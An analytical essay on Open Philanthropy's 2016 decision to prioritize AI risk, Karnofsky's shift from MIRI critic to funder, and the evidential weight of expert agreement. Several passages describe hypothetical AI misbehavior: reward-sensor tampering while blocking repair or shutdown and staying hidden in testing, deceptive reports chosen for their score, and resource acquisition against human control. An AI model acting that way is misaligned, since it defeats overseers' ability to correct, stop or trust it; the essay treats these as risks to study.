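# Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to prioritize AI risk and its debt to MIRI and FHI

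## Open Philanthropy, MIRI, FHI and the decision of 2016

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, made risks from advanced artificial intelligence a major priority. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained why in a series of blog posts. He thought there was a real chance that AI would change the world within twenty years as much as the industrial revolution had, and that such a change could end in a global catastrophe, through accident or deliberate misuse. Hardly any large donor was working on the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, both small, had been writing about it for years. Karnofsky and his colleagues had read their arguments, talked with their researchers and hired people who had worked there. Open Philanthropy then became an important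 funder of both institutes and of many other researchers who share the concern.

### The three organizations

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. GiveWell (2017) describes it as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It was first called GiveWell Labs, according to a note on Karnofsky's *Progress in 2014 and Plans for 2015* (2015), and Coefficient Giving, as the organization now calls itself, dates the launch of Open Philanthropy to 2014. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, listed six people who spent more than half their time on it at the start of 2015, including himself and Tuna, and about twice as many a year later. Grants grew faster, from less than $20 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2016, according to Karnofsky's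 *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017, and Karnofsky left in April 2024. When it took its new name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. Its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In September 2026 it was looking for founders to start new AI safety initiatives through its *Project Tailwind*.

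MIRI is the oldest of the three. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI and helped run the Singularity Summit conference. In 2013 they changed the name and turned to highly theoretical research on how to design a reliable AI system. Open Philanthropy gave this history in its 2016 write-up of a grant to MIRI, and put the institute's 2015 spending at $1.65 million. The funder's earlier overview of the cause, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), lists MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557 and puts the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. MIRI (2024) announced that its main focus was shifting from technical research to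 public communication and policy. In the autumn of 2026 it was still publishing policy memos, running a news channel called AI StopWatch and giving away copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with an initial three years of funding from the author James Martin. In those years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who worked there, calls the history an epitaph. Much of the early research concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or loses its long-term potential). The chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014,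 so Bostrom's case was in print before Open Philanthropy became a donor. Up to 2016, about 60% of FHI's income came from the Oxford Martin School, and the rest came equally from the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy later became its most important funder, and FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

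### What Open Philanthropy decided

At the end of April 2016, Karnofsky named AI risk as a major priority in his plan for the year. He gave his argument in May in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he called the cause a larger "bet" than Open Philanthropy was placing that year on any other focus area. Open Philanthropy was committing the time of senior staff. Karnofsky did not promise more money, because he was unsure whether the team would find large grants to make, and staff time was then scarcer than money anyway. Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI and had been a research associate at MIRI, would work on AI full time. Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, both generalists, would each give it a significant part of their time, which Karnofsky expected to slow other work, such as choosing new causes. He and his colleagues would review the decision in about a year.

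Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants alone did not show that it had prioritized AI risk. It set a target of at least $10 million each for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but no target for AI. It recommended about $11 million in AI grants that year, against a little over $21 million for biosecurity, about $20 million for criminal justice and about $15 million for farm animals. When Karnofsky reported back in March 2017, he still considered AI risk highly promising and kept the staff on it. The time spent on AI had disrupted other work less than he feared, since nothing else that was top priority had to stop. He also wrote that the team could not yet point to any tangible impact. A review after one year could show whether there were people worth funding, but it could hardly test the danger itself, which Karnofsky thought might be a century away.

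Most of the people in this story belonged to effective altruism or knew it well. Members of this movement try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many came to rank threats to humanity's survival among the most important causes. Karnofsky considered himself and many of his staff part of the movement, Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of it too, and most organizations working on AI risk in 2016 had ties to it.

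Open Philanthropy compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem gets from others. Tractability is how much progress a funder's money can bring.

Karnofsky considered AI something of an outlier in importance. He reasoned by expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a small chance of an enormous change can outweigh the near-certainty of a modest one. He put the chance that AI would cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within 20 years at 10% or more, and judged that the stakes more than made up for the chance that it wouldn't.

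Karnofsky also thought the case for neglectedness was fairly strong. AI research as a whole was well funded, but few people worked on its dangers, and they had little contact with mainstream researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, but had since turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Still, several well-funded AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks, and he acknowledged that they might end up doing all the work he had in mind.

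Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Work on a technology so far off and poorly understood, he wrote, "could easily be futile." He had once given weight to the idea that AI methods would change too much for present research to matter. He had since changed his mind, partly because he now took short timelines seriously and partly because conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that there was something to work on. He also thought that even if the early research came to nothing, funding it would bring more technically trained people into the field, and they might be useful later.

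A more cautious funder might have stopped there. Open Philanthropy practices what it calls hits-based giving: it funds many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few succeed enormously. To explain the idea, Open Philanthropy asked readers in 2016 to compare two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since a tenth of 5,000 is 500, the two have the same expected value, and Open Philanthropy would call them equally promising. The model is venture capital, and the historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. (Open Philanthropy conceded that survivorship bias might flatter such a list, because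 the failures are harder to find.)

A funder of this kind does not wait for strong evidence or defer to expert opinion, although Open Philanthropy would have taken it as a bad sign if no experts agreed with its view. This is a defensible way to choose grants, but it makes the choice a poor guide to whether the claim behind it is true. A funder that is content to be wrong nine times out of ten can sincerely back a claim that it thinks is probably false.

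### Transformative AI and its risks

The technology Karnofsky had in mind was "transformative AI," a term Open Philanthropy chose for its own purposes. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a longer definition, which a system can meet in any of these ways:

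- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that drives a transition of that size.
- It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of its total wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

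The term is deliberately broad. Bostrom's "superintelligence" is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, but a transformative system might lack many human abilities, so long as it had enough of them to change the world. The estimate of 10% in 20 years therefore includes machines that speed up science and do little else, and a person could accept it while thinking superintelligence far less likely. It is the probability that transformative AI will be developed, not that it will cause a disaster. Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole and treated the danger as a separate step in the argument.

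Karnofsky divided that danger mainly into two parts. One part, accident risk, is the risk of catastrophe from an AI system that pursues a badly specified goal, with no one intending the harm. He illustrated it with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A program that receives its score in an Atari game as its reward learns to play very well. A far more capable system acting in the world at large might discover that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that measures it, and then to keep people from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This is formally a correct solution, and it might stay hidden during testing if the system needed more knowledge of the world to find it than the tests provided.

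The value alignment problem, which underlies accident risk, is how to give a powerful AI system goals that match what people want. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that manages a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. GiveWell stressed in 2015 that the AI in such scenarios need not misunderstand its makers. It causes harm because it intensely pursues the precise, flawed goal they gave it.

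Misuse risk arises when an AI's owners have harmful goals, even if the AI does exactly what they intend. A dictatorship or a terrorist group might use powerful AI to do harm or seize power, and Karnofsky thought the possible damage was nearly limitless. He gave less priority to other harms, such as lost jobs, which he expected to develop gradually and fall short of a global catastrophe. Although AI risk was his largest bet of the year, his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, given that people would take precautions. He had encountered very large differences of opinion on this question.

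### Counting the judgments

Many more people hold these views now than in 2016, and Open Philanthropy set out to bring that about. According to Karnofsky, much of its near-term goal was to get more people, especially those with a technical background, thinking about how to reduce the risks. The agreement of a large research field may suggest that he was right, but how strongly depends on how that agreement arose.

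Suppose five newspapers report that a factory fire killed twelve people, and all five printed the same report from one news agency. If the agency was wrong, so are all five. A common source, like the agency here, is an argument, text or person from which several people took the same view. Opinions with a common source are weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions, though they can still be worth something. If an editor at one paper called the hospital before printing, and would have changed the story had the hospital given a different number, that paper's report adds some evidence of its own.

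Suppose next that the owner of one of the papers is so struck by the story that she endows an institute to study the fire, and that people who doubt the number seldom apply. Ten years later, nearly everyone at the institute agrees that twelve people died. Some of them have studied the records and are well informed. But the owner would see much the same agreement if the true number were nine, because of a selection effect, a pattern caused by how a group's members came to join it.

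Open Philanthropy's staff spent years on the question and consulted AI researchers from outside MIRI and FHI, so they did not simply repeat the two institutes' view. MIRI and FHI also had ties to each other. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008. If a funder adopts a view from two institutes and then pays researchers who hold it, it is unclear how many separate judgments their agreement represents.

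## How Karnofsky went from critic of MIRI to funder of the cause

In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors not to support MIRI because he thought its work would probably have no effect on the danger from AI, and that any effect it had would make things worse. Four years later he made AI risk a priority. He explained the change in September 2016 in a blog post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a much longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Transcripts of several of his earlier conversations fit his account fairly well, which is useful evidence because people tend to make a change of mind tidier in hindsight.

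### First doubts

In 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, Karnofsky met several people who later joined the effective altruism movement. They introduced him to Yudkowsky's ideas about the value alignment problem, and he accepted many of them at once. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle to him, he could easily imagine it as one of the most important developments in history, and he saw no particular reason why its goals should match human values.

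But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked at who else believed them. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did, and many people he talked to found the ideas silly. He concluded that there were probably good counterarguments, even if he didn't know what they were. He also had little confidence in MIRI's staff, who seemed to think they might build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking) well before any other group.

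He was therefore always closer to MIRI than the word "critic" suggests. He didn't think it was a good place to give money, but in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off.

MIRI's supporters kept telling Karnofsky that the goal mattered so much that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning Pascal's Mugging and rejected it himself. In the comments under the 2010 post, Karnofsky explained that he had no objection to small probabilities as such, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. But he had no number he trusted for MIRI's chance of success, and he suspected that the human brain cannot assign a low enough probability to a vague story.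 Nick Beckstead, who later became his colleague, replied that you can be unsure of a probability and still be sure that it exceeds one in a million.

Karnofsky began to look harder at MIRI in 2011, mostly in his own time. GiveWell was preparing to consider causes without strong evidence behind them, and more people were asking him about donating to MIRI. In May he spoke with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, and Dario Amodei joined the call. According to the transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Tallinn put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill us in double digits and compared MIRI's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky thought it was more like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. Amodei suspected that notions like "friendly AI" were so vague that they would not apply to whatever actually happened.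 (Amodei later advised Open Philanthropy and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which Karnofsky has since joined, as Wiblin (2025) mentions.)

### The 2012 critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, as MIRI was then called. He posted it on Less Wrong, the forum where many of MIRI's supporters wrote. Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna had commented on a draft.

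Karnofsky (2012) understood MIRI's plan to be working out a theory of "Friendliness" so that the first AGI would have goals in reasonable harmony with what people want. He thought that if MIRI built such an AGI, the chance of a catastrophe would be above 90%, even if MIRI believed it had an airtight argument that the goals were safe and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages, and that by MIRI's own account even a small error could be fatal.

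He also doubted the theory would ever matter. Specialized programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. Or programmers might find that making a machine intelligent and making it helpful were much the same job, as they seemed to be with Apple's assistant Siri. He thought it more than 90% likely that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

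Karnofsky also criticized the institute itself for weak arguments, a lack of impressive endorsements, and staff who believed they were unusually rational without much to show for it. A thief had taken $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of a year's budget. Karnofsky also suspected that MIRI decided whom to hire, and whose criticism to take seriously, partly based on who already shared its preconceptions.

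Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's new executive director, conceded much of the organizational criticism. In a comment under the critique, he wrote that the basic management MIRI had neglected for years was covered in a *For Dummies* guide to running nonprofits. In his full answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), he also admitted that MIRI's arguments were often vague. But he did not accept that the difficulty of Friendly AI counted against working on it. He replied that MIRI had always said it was difficult, and that an unfriendly AI was almost certain if nobody tried. He thought the objection had force only if there was a safer way to build AGI. Karnofsky had one in mind, and answered that there might also be others nobody had thought of yet.

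### Tools and agents

Google Maps considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one. If you don't like that route, you change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called a program like this a tool. He thought almost all software worked this way and saw no reason why AGI should be different.

Tools and agents both begin by working out which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. In a 2011 email to Tallinn, Karnofsky had reduced a tool to two lines of code, one that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and one that prints the prediction. Such a program has no goal in the world and so, he argued, no reason to deceive anyone. People could even use it to work out how to build a safe agent. He faulted MIRI for assuming that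 AGI would be an agent and publishing almost nothing to justify the assumption.

Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011 that he had not considered this scenario, but a day later he replied that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. Someone only has to write a small program that repeatedly asks the tool what to do next and then does it. Tallinn imagined a program that asked which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a tool this powerful would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take control of the world. He was therefore already worried about misuse risk when he doubted most of MIRI's case for accident risk.

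Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, disputed the idea that reporting is simple. No program can check every possible plan. Researchers took about 30 years and invented new methods to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube. A machine that finds better plans than people do would also need to invent methods, and its answers would depend on them. People could not check those answers. If the machine reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, its users have to trust it. The programmer can require explanations that people understand, but then has to define a good explanation mathematically, as something like "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality." A machine that instead scored its answers by their results might report something false because believing it would lead people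 to act in a way that produced a high score.

Yudkowsky also denied that most software needs human approval before it acts. Cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. People build agents because human approval is often slow or expensive.

He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design. But he argued that somebody would need to know which dangers it removed and which it left in place, and that finding this out was the kind of work MIRI wanted to do. That seems right, and it answers the charge that MIRI's research would be useless if AGI turned out to be a tool, but it leaves open how much safer a tool would be.

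### Why the experts' silence mattered

A simpler argument about experts lay behind the technical one. Karnofsky recalled believing in 2012, roughly, that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community has deep knowledge of it and credentials to match. MIRI did not look like that community, and the people who did were not endorsing MIRI. The easiest explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage.

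The tool idea was his guess at the counterargument. Friends in technical fields often found it intuitive, and he thought none of the MIRI supporters he asked had a good answer to it. The silence made him suspect a hidden objection, and the tool idea looked like one, so the suspicion and the idea each made the other more plausible.

In June 2012, Yudkowsky replied that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to many well-known AI thinkers, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Peter Norvig. He meant to excuse MIRI for not having discussed it. But if the idea had not occurred to leading researchers, it could hardly be the reason they were ignoring MIRI. Karnofsky reached that conclusion about two years later, when he noticed that AI researchers criticizing Bostrom's book did not use the tool AI argument either.

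### What changed between 2013 and 2015

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. They did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

Some technically trained people did engage. In October 2013 Karnofsky brought Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, to a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt doubts that designers have to build in safety from the ground up and questions whether mathematicians have the best skills for the work. Amodei doubts that an AI would be dangerous merely because nobody fully understood its vision system. But a person could accept all of these criticisms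 of MIRI's approach and still think the value alignment problem was real.

Karnofsky's opinion of MIRI's reasoning improved too. He met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again in January 2014, and the three agreed that multiplying huge stakes by tiny probabilities was a poor way to choose. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) includes his own summary, in which he calls many of the usual arguments for working on global catastrophic risks "right for the wrong reasons," because they leave out whether anyone else is already dealing with the problem. In the full transcript, *01 16 2014 conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he calls existential risks a great opportunity with far too little funding. When Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before trying to address risks such as bioterrorism and AI, Karnofsky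 said it was less than Good Ventures had. They still disagreed about AI itself.

That same month his team began a brief investigation of AI risk. By June he was saying publicly that he guessed the lack of activity in the field was not due to justified confidence that nothing needed doing. *Superintelligence* came out that summer, so he had started to change his mind before the event he considered most dramatic.

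He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it attracted a lot of favorable attention, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. His failed prediction was better evidence that opinion was shifting than a vague feeling would have been.

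Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky did not treat the broadly worded open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the meeting convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. However, researchers who think a danger is absurd are less likely to attend a conference about it, so their objections could have gone unheard.

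Learning about machine learning gave him evidence about AI itself rather than about people's opinions of it. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that he found it hard to imagine a machine acquiring general intelligence by trial and error, because it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world to practice in. He expected people to write the right algorithm themselves, as he believed they had for chess. The excitement about reinforcement learning and about deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, made him less sure. Reinforcement learning might make it easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its results, whereas his tool was supposed to show its reasoning to the user. He still thought tools had potential, but he saw a greater risk that nobody would manage to build them.

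### What a missing rebuttal is worth

Karnofsky called his new view of the experts the most important factor in his change of mind. Some made-up numbers illustrate how large its effect could be.

Suppose that if experts have a strong rebuttal, there is a 20% chance that it won't appear even after a bestseller has given them every reason to publish it, and that if they have never engaged with the question, there is an 80% chance that no strong rebuttal appears. A missing rebuttal is then four times as likely if experts never engaged, so it favors that explanation by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1.

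Now take someone who in 2012 gives an 80% chance to a hidden rebuttal and 20% to non-engagement, which is odds of 4 to 1 the other way. After the book comes out and no strong rebuttal appears, the two explanations are equally likely. If the conference provided a second piece of evidence of the same strength, independent of the first, non-engagement would be at 80%. (It was hardly independent, since many people at the conference must have known how the field had received the book.)

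Suppose this person thinks MIRI's argument has a 10% chance of being right if experts have a strong rebuttal. If they have never engaged with it, he relies on his own reading and gives it 40%. In 2012 his overall estimate is 0.8 × 10% plus 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. It rises to 25% after the book and 34% after the conference. Even if he becomes certain that the experts never engaged, it stops at 40%. The lack of a rebuttal removes a reason to disbelieve the argument, but the 40% comes entirely from his judgment of the argument itself. Someone who read the same argument and gave it 5% would end up at 5% or less.

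The ratio of 4 to 1 may be generous. In 2012 Karnofsky thought that experts had rebuttals but couldn't be bothered to share them. If that was still true in 2014, the probability of seeing no rebuttal even though experts had one might be 0.6, and the ratio would fall to 4 to 3. AI researchers also did criticize the book, but Karnofsky found their criticisms unpersuasive, so he observed only the absence of a rebuttal that convinced him. The book's reception was still informative, but less so than silence from the whole profession would have been.

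An argument gains credibility when capable critics try hard to refute it and fail. But Karnofsky's main finding was that most of the field had not tried. To the extent that he was right, the field's silence is weaker evidence for the argument.

Russell's agreement counts in favor of MIRI's argument because he is a recognized expert. Karnofsky had asked for impressive endorsements in 2012, and now he had one. But AI is a large field, and even a mistaken argument might find one distinguished supporter. The news about machine learning supports MIRI's argument more directly, by making it more likely that powerful AI will be an agent whose workings nobody understands, though it does not show that such an agent would have harmful goals.

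### The people who had thought about it most

By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that the experts he had been waiting for did not exist. AI risk mixed technical and social questions and had no bearing on any recognizable near-term problem, and no branch of computer science had a natural reason to study it. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

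This is plausible as a description of 2015, but it is a weaker reason to believe Bostrom and MIRI than it sounds, because of a selection effect. People who find the argument convincing may build a career on it, while those who don't read an article or two and go back to their own work. If Karnofsky was right in 2012 that MIRI favored people who shared its preconceptions, the effect was even stronger.

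Karnofsky had also read their work and met them, so he was not going by hours alone. He had come to think that key staff at MIRI and FHI gave positive arguments for their estimates, which were usually that an important scenario had a probability of at least 1% or 10%. Carl Shulman, one of the people who had told him about these ideas years earlier, impressed him most. Karnofsky thought Shulman read the literature as critically as GiveWell did. These are good reasons to take someone's argument seriously but weaker reasons to accept it without checking, particularly on a subject where, as Karnofsky had complained in 2012, nobody gets feedback from the world when they are wrong.

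He concluded from the episode that he should be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument, and that he should give more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant people in effective altruism. The first conclusion follows from what he had found out about AI researchers, but the second needs evidence that these effective altruists tend to be right.

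### Trust in the cause and trust in the community

For years Karnofsky had considered AI risk a strange obsession of the effective altruism community. By 2016 he saw the community's focus on it as a case of early insight, and this was one of the biggest reasons his opinion of effective altruists had improved. That made him more inclined to believe that the arguments associated with them, including those about AI, were well reasoned. He had also become more hopeful about speculative, long-term projects in general. He acknowledged that these changes were driven by several factors, "including by each other."

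Beliefs can support one another quite legitimately. Suppose a friend recommends a restaurant that you have never tried. You walk past, see a long queue and decide that it is probably good. You now trust your friend's taste a little more, and it makes sense to take her next tip more seriously. But you can't go on to reason that this restaurant must be better still, because someone with such good taste recommended it. All you have seen is the queue, and you would be counting it twice. It would be different if you had already eaten well at other places she suggested. (And if she has been telling the whole neighborhood about the restaurant, the queue is not worth much either.)

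Suppose you start with odds of 1 to 4 that AI risk deserves funding, and the events of 2014 and 2015 favor it by 4 to 1. You are now at even odds. If those events also make you trust the community, and you double the odds because of that trust, you reach 2 to 1, or 67%, without having learned anything new.

Karnofsky had other evidence about the community. Several of its organizations had lasted longer and seemed better run than he had predicted, and MIRI was among those that had improved. He also admired the reasoning of people like Shulman. He could reasonably trust their claims about AI more because of all this, although well-run organizations can be wrong about the future. His new optimism about speculative projects came partly from the history of philanthropy, a source independent of MIRI. But that history is evidence about whether such projects can succeed, and it doesn't make danger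 from AI more likely.

Karnofsky did not separate the trust in the community that he based on AI risk from the trust he based on other things, so nobody can say how much he counted twice. It was probably not much, since he listed his better opinion of the community among the lesser reasons for changing his mind about AI, well behind the lack of counterarguments. A larger problem is that he counted bringing attention to AI risk as one of the community's accomplishments, which people can do whether or not the risk is real. Calling it early insight assumes that they were right. Karnofsky acknowledged that this was far from settled, and that he wasn't certain he had been correct to change his mind.

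Another reason he gave for trusting effective altruists was that most of the causes that excited them did very well when Open Philanthropy compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability between 2013 and 2015. Besides AI risk, he named farm animal welfare and biosecurity. He concluded that the community's excitement predicted, better than he had thought, which causes he would find promising after more investigation.

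This test is weaker because the funder and the community shared the goal of doing as much good as possible. Karnofsky called the community the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural peer group. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had come from FHI, and he thought his changing social circle had played a real but relatively minor part. People with similar values and many of the same friends will tend to pick similar causes even if none of them has special insight. If, for example, the chance of such an overlap were 0.9 when the community is good at finding causes and 0.6 when it merely shares the funder's outlook, the overlap would favor real skill by only 3 to 2. Anyone who uses the overlap as a reason to trust the community about AI also has to leave AI off the list, which leaves farm animals and biosecurity.

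## Which parts of the 2016 argument came from MIRI and FHI

By 2016 Karnofsky trusted MIRI and FHI far more than he had in 2012, but much of his argument for prioritizing AI risk came from his technical advisers, the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. The argument, which he published in May 2016, rests on five premises, and only one came mainly from MIRI and FHI.

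| No. | Premise | Main source | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformative AI may come soon | Discussions with the technical advisers, with some support from an FHI survey | From elsewhere |
| 2 | It could cause a catastrophe by accident | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Inherited in 2015, adapted in 2016 |
| 3 | It could cause a catastrophe through misuse | Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky's own earlier worries | From elsewhere |
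| 4 | Few people work on these risks | Open Philanthropy's own review of the field | From elsewhere |
| 5 | People can do useful work now | The technical advisers and existing machine learning research | Mostly from elsewhere |

Karnofsky's team established through its own research that few people worked on the risks. Karnofsky later recalled that the team hired Daniel Dewey during 2015 to map the field. Dewey had come from FHI, but an outsider can easily check a list of funders and research groups. That year, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had $10 million from Musk to give away and received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. This suggests that researchers lacked money more than interest, though an offer of money also creates interest.

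### Bostrom's three claims

Karnofsky referred readers to his team's earlier writing for the details of accident risk. The fullest account is GiveWell's August 2015 overview, which GiveWell warned it had not vetted as thoroughly as its usual recommendations. GiveWell quoted a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom combines three claims.

Bostrom first argues that the earliest superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage. Such a machine could shape the whole future of life that began on Earth, so that future would depend on its goals.

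Bostrom then argues that a superintelligence need not have humane goals. According to his orthogonality thesis, great intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi, and he thinks such a machine would be technically much easier to build than one that values human welfare.

His third claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. A machine that calculates pi can always use more computers and energy, and it can't calculate anything if someone switches it off. People might switch it off, and they are also made of atoms it could use. Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily become extinct, and quickly. In another of his examples, a machine turns the Solar System into a computer to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers.

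Bostrom's argument depends on all three claims. Without the decisive advantage, a machine with strange goals would be dangerous, but people could withdraw it from use. Whether it gets that advantage depends largely on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom thought a fast or medium-speed transition was more likely than a slow one. GiveWell was less sure, and pointed out that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

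The orthogonality thesis also leaves open whether a superintelligence is likely to have good or bad goals, since it is only the claim that any goal is possible. Bostrom concludes that bad goals are likely by adding that they are easier to build and that nobody will get good ones without a special effort. Someone who thinks that companies would make that effort anyway, because customers want machines that do what they mean, can accept the thesis and still expect things to go well.

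GiveWell called the argument highly speculative, and it doubted that AI would necessarily act as an agent or be broad enough in its abilities to take control. But it thought the scenarios plausible enough to prepare for.

### Human evolution as evidence

To explain why, GiveWell listed seven considerations. It began with two about human beings.

People dominate other species, probably because they are more intelligent, and the welfare of many animals now depends on what people decide. If machines became much more capable than people, human welfare might depend on the machines in the same way. The machines could harm people without hating them, much as people have driven out other species mostly by competing with them for land and food.

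The other consideration is that a machine only somewhat more intelligent than people might have enormous effects. Humans evolved from their hominid ancestors in a relatively short time, so natural selection had little opportunity to improve the brain. The improvement may therefore have been small on an absolute scale, yet it turned a mammal with limited influence into one that has changed the whole planet.

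GiveWell said in footnotes 14 and 15, which have the same wording, that as far as it knew, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made these arguments first. It referred readers to a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky for the details. It also said that these were its impressions and that it had not documented the factual claims.

These comparisons make the danger easier to imagine, but they are imprecise. A single person without tools or education does not dominate anything. Much of humanity's power comes from accumulated and shared knowledge, and an AI would face a civilization that already has it. Humans would also design and test the AI and decide when to release it, while chimpanzees had no such control over humans. However, a machine trained on human writing could pick up much of humanity's accumulated knowledge at once.

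A table in Bostrom's book supplied a third consideration, that AI might learn to program, plan, persuade and break into computers better than people. Two more came from Steinhardt: a system that learns quickly in an open-ended world is hard to make safe by trial and error, and people may lose control of systems they don't understand. Another, which GiveWell based on reading and conversations, was that nobody clearly knew how to build an advanced agent that avoided these problems, and that existing methods were much better at acquiring knowledge than at acquiring the right goals.

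The remaining consideration was the open letter that many prominent researchers signed after FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Dewey wrote with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, was attached to the letter and included loss of control among many topics. GiveWell reasoned that the signers either meant to support research on loss of control, which was a reason to take the problem more seriously, or had signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern.

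Agreement and careless signing can't both raise the probability that the danger is real. If agreement raises it, the absence of agreement must lower it at least slightly. GiveWell's reasoning works better if the two outcomes support different premises. Agreement would suggest that the danger is real, and careless signing would suggest that few qualified people are looking into it.

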